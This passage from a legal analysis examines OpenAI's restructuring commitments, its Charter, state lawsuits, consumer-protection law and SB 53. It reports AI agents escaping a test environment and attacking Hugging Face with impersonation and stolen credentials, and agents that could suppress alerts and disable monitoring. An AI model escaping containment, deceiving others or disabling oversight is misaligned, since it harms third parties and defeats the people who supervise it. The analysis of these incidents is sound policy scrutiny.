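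- **Paragraph 10:** The committee's chair cannot sit on the Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- **Paragraph 11:** The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The committee's power depends heavily on what counts as "safety and security", which the memorandum doesn't define. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, host Rob Wiblin reasoned that if the members can define the term themselves, they could put almost any constraint on releases. His guest was Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote Not for Private Gain's statements on the restructuring. Whitmer thought it would be "a big failure mode" to leave the job to four volunteer directors without staff.

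Under paragraph 19, the OpenAI Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to certain changes. He can use that time to investigate and to hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but he has no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop a change.

| What would change | Must the Foundation agree? | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
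| The Group's mission | Yes | 21 days' notice |
| Control of the Group | Yes | 21 days' notice |
| The Foundation's sole right to appoint the Group's directors | Yes | 21 days' notice |
| Headquarters, if moved out of California | Yes, by implication | 21 days' notice |
| The safety committee's authority | The Foundation decides | Advance notice, with no set period |
| The contract giving the committee its approval right | Yes, as a party to it | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
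| The Group's governance guidelines | Yes | No notice required |
| The Charter | Not stated | No notice required |

The Charter has the least protection of any item in the table. The attorney general might still hear about a change to it, because senior staff of the Group must be available to meet his office every quarter. But OpenAI would not have to tell him about a change before making it.

### Delaware's statement of no objection

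Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on October 9, 2024. She hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She issued a Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she made OpenAI's commitments a condition of issuing it.

California and Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments from OpenAI. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the documents paragraph by paragraph, and the only California commitments without a Delaware counterpart concern OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

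The documents differ more in form. California's is an agreement between two parties, while Delaware's is a statement by one official, so a breach of contract claim would be less straightforward in Delaware. Jennings could instead argue that OpenAI obtained her approval with a commitment it then broke, or use the broken commitment as evidence that the Foundation's directors neglected their duty. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, Whitmer thinks both attorneys general can sue if OpenAI violates the documents.

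### Must OpenAI follow the Charter or only publish it?

In paragraph 4 of the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the Group "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The notes to the 80,000 Hours episode go further and say that the Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, "remains binding". In its November 2025 statement, Not for Private Gain wrote that the attorneys general had required the Group to "adopt" the Charter.

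There is a reasonable case for this broader reading. Not for Private Gain reports that a lawyer in Delaware's office told the Financial Times that the Charter "was important to us" and was among the key concessions. A promise only to keep the Charter online would have conceded little, since it had already been there for more than seven years. In its announcement, the Delaware Department of Justice described the commitment as the Group "using the principles" in the Charter and didn't mention publication. The California memorandum also contains the words "will use", and OpenAI vouched for the accuracy of everything it represented there.

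The wording of paragraph 4 nonetheless favors the narrower reading, since it expressly requires only publication. The drafters used direct language when they wanted to control conduct, writing that the Foundation's directors "shall" act in furtherance of the mission. They could as easily have written that the Group "shall follow" the Charter.

Paragraph 1 also suggests that paragraph 4 does not oblige the Group to stop competing with a rival. In paragraph 1, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to the directors' fiduciary duties. Paragraph 4 has no such exception. If OpenAI's lawyers had thought it required the Group to stop competing, they would surely have wanted the exception there too, since giving up the race to build AGI is a far bigger sacrifice than keeping its headquarters in California.

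The Delaware evidence is also of limited help in California. Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the agreed terms, and "no other understandings, oral or otherwise" bind the parties. A California judge could still use outside evidence to interpret "will use", but remarks from Delaware's office mainly show what Delaware wanted. At the start of the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta, the state's attorney general, lists the gains as the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety and OpenAI's staying in California.

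Even critics who favor the broader reading apply it inconsistently. Not For Private Gain conceded in November 2025 that the clause would bind the Group only if it were in the Group's certificate. In its September 2026 assessment, it again wrote that the Group had to adopt the Charter, but it also summarized the commitment as "publishes the OpenAI Charter" and rated OpenAI compliant because the page was still online.

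| What the Group does | If it must only publish the Charter | If it must also follow the Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the Charter offline | Breach | Breach |
| Deletes the stop-and-assist clause from the page | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| Keeps the page but decides to ignore the clause | No breach | Perhaps a breach, but hard to prove until a rival qualifies |
| Keeps competing with a rival that meets the conditions | No breach | Breach, if the clause is definite enough to enforce |

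The second row depends on which version of the Charter the parties meant. They did not mention future versions, so by the usual presumption they meant the text online in October 2025. If so, even under the narrower reading, OpenAI can no longer remove the clause without getting the attorney general's consent or risking a lawsuit.

"Bindingly published" is therefore more accurate than "binding". But the description in paragraph 4 still has some legal importance, because the attorney general relied on OpenAI's representations when he agreed not to object. If the Group never intended to use the Charter's principles, OpenAI misled him, but that would be hard to prove. In its May 2025 letter to his office, OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" about its continuing commitment to its founding principles. The new principles it published in April 2026 omit the clause, but they are weak evidence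 of what it intended six months earlier.

OpenAI told California that the Group would use the Charter's principles, but in June 2026 it named the new principles as the ones guiding its work. This makes it doubtful that the description it gave California is still accurate. The attorney general could ask at a quarterly meeting which set the Group uses when the two conflict.

### Who can enforce the memorandum

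Only the attorney general clearly has the right to sue under the memorandum. Paragraph 23 limits the memorandum's terms to the parties, so an employee, a member of the public or a rival lab hoping for OpenAI's help would have great difficulty enforcing paragraph 4. Stockholders with at least 2% of the Group's shares may be able to sue over the safety provision in its certificate, but that provision doesn't mention the Charter.

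Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum specifies no remedy, such as a fine, a formula for damages or a procedure for correcting a breach. The court would presumably use its ordinary powers to order the Foundation to do what it promised. It could easily order OpenAI to restore a web page or publish a report. An order to assist a rival would be much harder to write, even on the broader reading, because the stop-and-assist clause is vague.

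The attorney general may have a more serious threat, because he could argue that he is free to object again if OpenAI left out material facts. Paragraph 22 makes his promise not to object conditional on there being no such omissions, and paragraph 28 reserves all his rights.

A coalition of labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal in May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Coalition member Orson Aguilar said that evidence from Musk's lawsuit increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts during the review. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a check on whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. Its accusation is unproven. An objection would also be much harder to act on now than in October 2025, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and a court would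 hesitate to undo a structure on which those investors relied.

Both states have since used powers outside their agreements with OpenAI. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists only statutes on unfair competition and nuisance. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. An attorney general who can seek civil penalties under a statute has less reason to sue under an agreement that provides no such penalties.

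### OpenAI's record in the first year

In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on twenty commitments. It found that OpenAI had met five and presumed it had met eight more, mostly because no public evidence suggested otherwise. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors on the Group's board. It rated the other four partial, uncertain or too early to judge.

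Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested two delays. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers, and it suggests that the committee is more than a formality. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or why the committee wanted them. The public therefore can't tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release that OpenAI's executives badly wanted.

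The committee's resources are a weaker point. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. When Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he said that the Group "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the Foundation's supervisory role. That may be too harsh, since the question was about research, but Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group.

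The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was the hardest test of the safety commitments. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents brought down one of OpenAI's internal servers on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training and evaluation while it strengthened its safeguards, and said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

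These facts point to poor safety practice, but they don't establish a breach of paragraph 8. That paragraph governs what the Group's directors may consider when they decide safety issues, and employees made the known decisions in June and July. A director who considers only the mission complies with the paragraph even if the decision is bad. To prove a breach, the state would need evidence that the directors had let cost or competition influence them.

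OpenAI met its deadline, one year after the restructuring, to appoint a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The two directors it added in July 2026 joined both boards, but on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum" because the two boards still overlap almost entirely.

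Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a new director doesn't strictly satisfy the paragraph. Delaware's version avoids this problem because it simply requires two directors who are not on the Group's board. Neither group of critics has raised the point, and a court would probably accept the appointment because it serves the paragraph's purpose.

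Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he wanted outsiders to judge the company by behavior they could verify.

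The annual report that OpenAI promised in paragraph 17 would help them do that. The Group must publish a report "at least annually" that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. If the first year began with the restructuring, the report was due by late October 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI could reply that the memorandum sets no date and that companies usually report after their financial year ends. Paragraph 17 does not require the confirmation of the stop-and-assist clause that Not For Private Gain requested, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the Charter.

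## Public safety statements under consumer and AI law

California's attorney general can use the 2025 memorandum to enforce only what OpenAI agreed with his office. Under consumer protection law, a state can also sue over OpenAI's public statements, such as a blog post or safety page, if they were likely to mislead readers. Since January 2026, a California statute has also required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write.

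### Promises, facts and aspirations

The main federal rule on deception is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and most states have a similar statute. The commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. California's attorney general must show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public. Neither test requires proof that the speaker meant to deceive or that a particular person believed the statement.

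The statement must still have been false or misleading when the lab made it, so deception law applies most easily to claims of present fact. If a lab tells the public that it monitors every test of a new model, investigators can compare the claim with the lab's records. A promise about the future is neither true nor false when the lab makes it, and breaking it later doesn't make it a lie. But making a promise implies an intention to keep it, which is a claim about the present. A state could win by proving, probably from internal documents, that the lab never had that intention. An aspiration, such as hoping to benefit humanity, is even harder to challenge because it is difficult to imagine a record that would prove it false.

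| What OpenAI has told the public | Type | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should benefit all of humanity | Aspiration | Almost nothing |
| It will stop competing with a qualifying rival and assist it | Promise | OpenAI did not intend to |
| It will devote 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to controlling superhuman AI | Promise | OpenAI did not intend to |
| The Charter sets out "the principles we use" | Present fact | OpenAI does not use them |
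| It tests experimental models under constant oversight (California's paraphrase) | Present fact | Nobody was watching |

The compute pledge shows what evidence of intention might look like. If OpenAI's leaders thought in July 2023 that it was unrealistic, as the chief technology officer reportedly said later, the pledge was misleading from the start. A plaintiff in Hawaii has asked a court to make OpenAI reinstate it. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes the plaintiff's effort to pause the company's products in the state until it adopts the safety measures it has called necessary. Deception law is poorly suited to reinstating the pledge, since few people can have chosen ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided up its chips.

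Regulators have sometimes treated a broken promise as deceptive without proving that the company planned to break it. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told customers it would never share their personal information. When the business failed in 2000, it offered the information for sale, and the Federal Trade Commission sued. The case is weak authority for a pledge made without asking readers for anything in return, because it settled and Toysmart's customers had handed over their details under the promise.

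The Charter is more exposed to a deception claim than the stop-and-assist clause alone would be, because OpenAI introduces it as the principles the company currently uses. If OpenAI's records showed that nobody had consulted the Charter for years, that description would be false whatever OpenAI intended in 2018. OpenAI arguably also repeats the promise every day it leaves the clause online, which would make its current intentions relevant. A state would still have to explain which decisions by members of the public the statement affected, and applying for a job at OpenAI is a more convincing example than choosing a chatbot.

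### Vague praise and checkable claims

Courts do not impose liability for "puffery", praise so vague that no sensible person would rely on it. Some of the most useful decisions come from securities cases, in which investors sue companies over misleading statements. Investors have to prove more than a consumer regulator does, including that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, but courts distinguish praise from fact in much the same way.

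In 2010 Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard after the company found that he had broken its code of conduct. A union pension fund sued, arguing that the company had misled shareholders by publishing the code and promoting its high ethical standards. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), reasoning that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational" because it describes how people ought to behave and does not guarantee that they all do. The judges also worried that a company would otherwise be liable to its shareholders whenever anyone broke the code.

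An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Massey had told investors that safety was its priority and had published accident rates to support the claim. Investors alleged that the rates were too low because the company had not counted all its injuries. A federal judge let their claims proceed in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012), and the company's new owner later settled for $265 million.

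A lab's charter is more like Hewlett-Packard's ethics code than Massey's accident rates. OpenAI could defend most of its Charter by quoting the Ninth Circuit almost word for word, although the stop-and-assist clause is more definite than an ordinary ethics code. Statements about how often a lab tests its models, or who watches the tests, are closer to the accident rates. An inaccurate description of a lab's precautions is easier to sue over the more precise it is.

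### Who can sue a nonprofit

The Federal Trade Commission has limited power over charities because its statute covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the commission act against a nonprofit association of dentists because the association gave its members substantial economic benefits, such as insurance and lobbying. The commission can also pursue a sham charity that enriches its insiders, but it generally cannot pursue a genuine charity that spends its income on its purposes.

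The OpenAI Foundation would probably argue that it is such a charity, even though most of its wealth consists of shares in a business. The commission could avoid this argument by suing OpenAI Group, which sells ChatGPT. A lab without a commercial subsidiary, such as EleutherAI, faces much less risk of action by the commission.

State attorneys general face no comparable restriction. California's Unfair Competition Law applies to corporations and associations whether or not they seek a profit, if the conduct is a business practice. Florida's statute expressly includes nonprofits in its definition of trade or commerce. Both states can therefore sue a nonprofit lab and its for-profit subsidiary together, and both have done so.

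The First Amendment protects contributions to public debate much more strongly than advertising, so a lab might argue that its safety statements are contributions to public debate. Nike made this argument after a California resident, Marc Kasky, accused it of lying in press releases and letters about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to people who might buy its products. By the same reasoning, OpenAI Group's account of how it tests its models is probably commercial speech. An essay by the Foundation on what AGI might do for humanity probably isn't, because the Foundation sells nothing and the essay describes no product.

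Private plaintiffs can also use California's statute, but unlike an attorney general, they must have lost money or property. Four advocacy groups are testing this requirement in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies and both OpenAI entities as defendants. The groups' lawyers include Whitmer, who co-wrote Not for Private Gain. Such groups may rely on a 2023 case in which the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to countering the insurer's conduct.

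### California's suit of November 16, 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice alleges in the complaint that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to keep models from causing damage outside. OpenAI had also given assurances of strict control and constant oversight during its experimental tests. Bonta claims that it removed protections during testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents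 had escaped.

Some of these allegations are stronger than others. Courts often dismiss words like "appropriate" and "robust" as puffery, and OpenAI could point out that it had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. But a court can check the claim of "constant oversight". Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI may have had other forms of oversight, but the admission makes "constant" hard to defend.

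Bonta also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies. These include the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published procedure for assessing and managing the most serious risks from its models, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring the framework called for. Breaking a voluntary policy is not in itself illegal, but it can prove that OpenAI misled the public if the company led people to believe it was following the policy. Deception law can therefore give legal force to a document even if no board has adopted it and no regulator has approved it.

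One of the state's two legal grounds is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong summary of the complaint, explains how Bonta uses each part. Bonta alleges that the fraudulent practices include OpenAI's public statements and its agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials to get into other organizations' systems. The claim about the agents is unusual because it treats deception by software as deception by the company. The alleged unfair practices include developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. The claims about the agents' conduct and the missing safeguards do not depend on what OpenAI had told anyone.

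The other ground is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. California has used it against companies that promoted lead paint for homes. It would apply even to a lab that had made no public statements about safety.

Bonta wants an injunction that would force OpenAI to change its practices, an order to end the nuisance, and the surrender of profits from the allegedly unlawful conduct. He also wants OpenAI to repay people and organizations that lost money (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), and he seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

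The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. The maximum would be $44 million if it counted the roughly 17,600 separate actions in the Hugging Face attack, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians who had read a misleading page. Judges can set a lower amount for each violation. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeals court counted the company's misleading communications and upheld about $302 million in penalties.

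An injunction could affect OpenAI more than any of these sums. If a judge ordered the company to monitor every test of an advanced model, OpenAI would be legally required to do what it had only told the public it did, and it could be punished for contempt if it stopped.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing similar incidents. This response addresses the demand for an injunction better than the deception claim, because neither other labs' difficulties nor OpenAI's later precautions make its earlier descriptions of its testing true.

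The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The dispute affects the claims themselves because the records Bonta has requested are the most likely source of proof of what OpenAI knew when it described its testing.

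Bonta does not mention the OpenAI Charter or the 2025 memorandum in his opening account of his case, and his claims require neither. He can prove deception by comparing what OpenAI said about its testing with what happened, without evidence of the directors' reasons.

Bonta's decision to sue the Foundation is harder to assess. In the opening paragraphs, he refers to the Foundation and the Group together as "OpenAI" and does not distinguish what each said or did. The Group builds and tests the models, and controlling a company does not normally make the owner liable for everything it does. The state will probably have to show that the Foundation approved the statements, took part in the unsafe testing, or had control over safety that it failed to use. The powers of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could help the state prove the last of these.

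### Florida's suit of June 2026

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI on June 1. His suit concerns ChatGPT, not experimental models. He accuses OpenAI of presenting the chatbot as safe and reliable when it gave false information, encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, and fostered addiction in children.

| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | The Foundation and the Group | The Foundation, the Group, three other OpenAI companies and Sam Altman |
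| Alleged danger | Experimental models that escape from tests | ChatGPT's effects on the people who use it |
| Statements at issue | Claims about monitoring, safeguards and secure testing | Claims that ChatGPT is safe, trustworthy and reliable |
| Main legal grounds | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Deceptive and unfair practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance |
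| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 for each defendant | $10,000 |

The Florida grounds and penalty come from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Florida makes much more use of OpenAI's mission than California does. In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier quotes the mission and OpenAI's statement that safety is therefore "core" to it, and presents them as part of a marketing campaign to attract users. He also quotes OpenAI's 2015 announcement that it would be free of the need for financial returns, which he describes as a promise that lasted only until 2019.

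OpenAI's mission is unlikely to win the case for Florida. A statement that safety is "core" to a company's purpose is the kind the Ninth Circuit found aspirational in the Hewlett-Packard case, though a Florida court would not have to follow that decision. The 2015 announcement is even weaker evidence, since ChatGPT did not exist for another seven years. Both quotations work better as background to OpenAI's specific assurances that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers. A court can test those assurances, and a parent might find them more believable when reading them together with a general commitment to safety.

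Florida has more concrete evidence about testing. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the allegation that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to the suit, the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". If OpenAI was telling users at the time that it tested its models thoroughly, Florida could compare those statements with the alleged testing, much as the investors compared Massey's accident rates with its injuries.

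Florida also uses the mission to argue that the Foundation can be sued in its courts. Uthmeier argues that the Foundation is the governing parent, responsible for "establishing the organization's safety mission" and for publishing the rules on how OpenAI's models should behave. The Foundation could answer that setting a mission in San Francisco is not doing business in Florida. But it has told regulators that it controls OpenAI's safety, and the more convincingly it says so, the harder it becomes to deny responsibility when a product causes harm.

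Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT before California filed its case. In October, OpenAI responded to those suits by saying it had built protections for children into the chatbot and would continue to improve it.

### How SB 53 makes a safety framework binding

Deception law penalizes a lab for misdescribing its precautions, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also penalizes it for not taking the precautions it has published. *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes SB 53 as the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

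The act defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a developer of such a model that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Charities are not exempt. OpenAI Group easily qualifies. The Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI almost certainly do not, so their safety statements are subject only to the general law.

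A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons such as biological ones, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must describe how the developer handles subjects such as danger thresholds, outside assessments, security and the risks of using its models internally.

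The duty to comply comes with two rules on false statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that makes a false statement or fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Hirst and Hossain report that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" as it prepared to enforce California's new AI laws.

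If OpenAI copied the stop-and-assist clause into its framework, continuing to race against a qualifying rival would break a statute as well as a pledge. But OpenAI could easily avoid this, because the act lets a developer change its framework. A framework therefore binds a lab only for as long as the lab chooses to keep it, though the lab must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

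The maximum fine would do little to deter a company as rich as OpenAI, unless the state could prove thousands of violations. The investigation and the publicity would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

Since the Charter is not OpenAI's statutory framework, the duty to comply does not cover it. The ban on false statements might cover the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, because the clause is OpenAI's stated plan for one kind of dangerous race. If OpenAI told the public that it was ready to carry out the clause when it had made no preparations, the attorney general could argue that it had misrepresented how it manages catastrophic risk. The case would be much weaker if OpenAI had only left the clause on its website.

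### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework well before SB 53 became law and last revised it in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI, listed specific differences between the two frameworks in its September 2026 update and called the new one "watered-down".

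| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal safety group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | Not given this responsibility |
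| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

Not For Private Gain's account of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the difference could matter. OpenAI concluded that the model had critical capabilities in cyber operations. It paused some training and evaluation, then restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3. The Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with the pause but calls its compliance with the framework inconsistent. If the stricter document were enforceable under SB 53, the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had stopped development when it should have, but the newer document contains no such commitment for him to enforce.

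He might argue that SB 53 covers both. The act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition. OpenAI would reply that the act requires a developer to publish one framework and comply with it, and that it has made clear which document it chose. OpenAI's reading seems more natural, because the other would turn every detailed safety policy into a statutory duty, including policies that a lab published long before the act existed.

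The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. It published the narrower framework about three months later. The dispute may not have influenced that change, but it gave OpenAI's lawyers a good reason to want fewer and clearer commitments.

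The new framework's narrow scope may also help explain why California based its November suit on older law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, which the framework barely covers because it is mainly about released models. But SB 53 requires a framework to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that models get around oversight. If OpenAI's framework barely addresses those risks, the attorney general could challenge the framework itself as inadequate.

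### Whether the law leads labs to promise less

A lab that falls short of its framework can avoid penalties under SB 53 by improving its conduct or by weakening the framework, and weakening the framework is much easier. The act encourages this to some extent because it specifies which subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the developer. A cautious lawyer will replace "will" with "may" wherever the act allows it. OpenAI's new wording on outside testing looks like an example.

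The two frameworks are nevertheless weak evidence that SB 53 made OpenAI promise less overall. OpenAI also wrote the new framework for European regulators, and documents written to meet specific legal requirements tend to include little else. It also kept the Preparedness Framework in force and announced in August 2026 that it would add new safeguards to it. A company that only wanted to limit its liability would more likely have withdrawn that framework. So far, OpenAI has made a short list of promises that the state can penalize it for breaking and kept a longer list that it follows voluntarily.

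Deception law narrows the gap between the two lists, since a lab that claims to follow the longer one can be liable if the claim is false. Unfortunately, it also gives labs a reason to disclose less, because a lab that has published nothing about how it monitors its tests cannot have misled anyone about that monitoring.

The same incentive affects how openly labs discuss danger. The four advocacy groups in the November suit quote the companies' warnings as proof that the companies knew their technology was unsafe. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He could hardly ignore such evidence, but the next lab that makes a similar discovery may publish less about it because of his complaint.

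Some features of the law weaken the incentive for labs to say less about safety. SB 53 requires reports on new models and serious safety incidents, so labs cannot stay silent about everything. Nuisance claims and claims that a business practice is unfair do not depend on what a lab has said, so silence does not prevent them. California could also add minimum commitments to SB 53, such as mandatory outside testing. OpenAI has instead asked for more flexibility, recommending in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* that California treat a developer as compliant if it has signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

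Neither consumer law nor SB 53 requires a lab to promise to stop competing with a safer rival. Lawyers for a lab considering such a pledge in 2026 would probably advise calling it an aspiration, keeping it out of the lab's statutory framework, and avoiding the word "commit".

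## Whether breaking a pledge breaches a director's duty

A claim for breach of fiduciary duty is brought against a lab's directors and depends on how well they served the charity, whereas a claim to enforce a pledge depends on what the lab owed to someone who relied on it. The two claims can have different outcomes. In the News Corp. case, the investors' contract claim survived while their claim against the directors failed. A board could also breach its duty by dropping a pledge that nobody could enforce as a promise.

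No court appears to have decided whether abandoning a pledge like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause breaches a director's duty. The question would arise if a rival met every condition in the clause and OpenAI Group kept competing with it. The OpenAI Foundation's directors do not run the business, but they appoint and can remove the Group's directors. In its November 2025 statement, Not for Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove Group directors who were undermining the mission. The claim would be that the Foundation's board failed to use its powers when the mission required it.

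### The argument for a breach

1. The directors of a charity must advance its charitable purpose.
2. The pledge states what that purpose requires in a particular situation.
3. The directors knew about the pledge and knew that the situation had arisen.
4. They departed from the pledge without a reason connected to the purpose.
5. They therefore breached their duty.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the directors had no purpose-related reason. If a board makes a major decision for reasons that have nothing to do with its charity's purpose, it has probably breached its duty whether or not anyone made a pledge. So the argument can work even if the pledge doesn't bind the directors. The pledge can instead be evidence of what they knew, of what the board once thought the purpose required, and of carelessness or disloyalty if they reversed course without explanation.

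### The duty to advance the purpose

The main authority for the duty is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931, and by the 1980s his grandson Fred controlled it. The younger Fred secretly made his wife and four children members of the foundation, which gave them the power to choose its directors. In 1986 they removed his three siblings from the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined the case, partly to challenge a stock deal that the younger Fred and all three siblings had approved.

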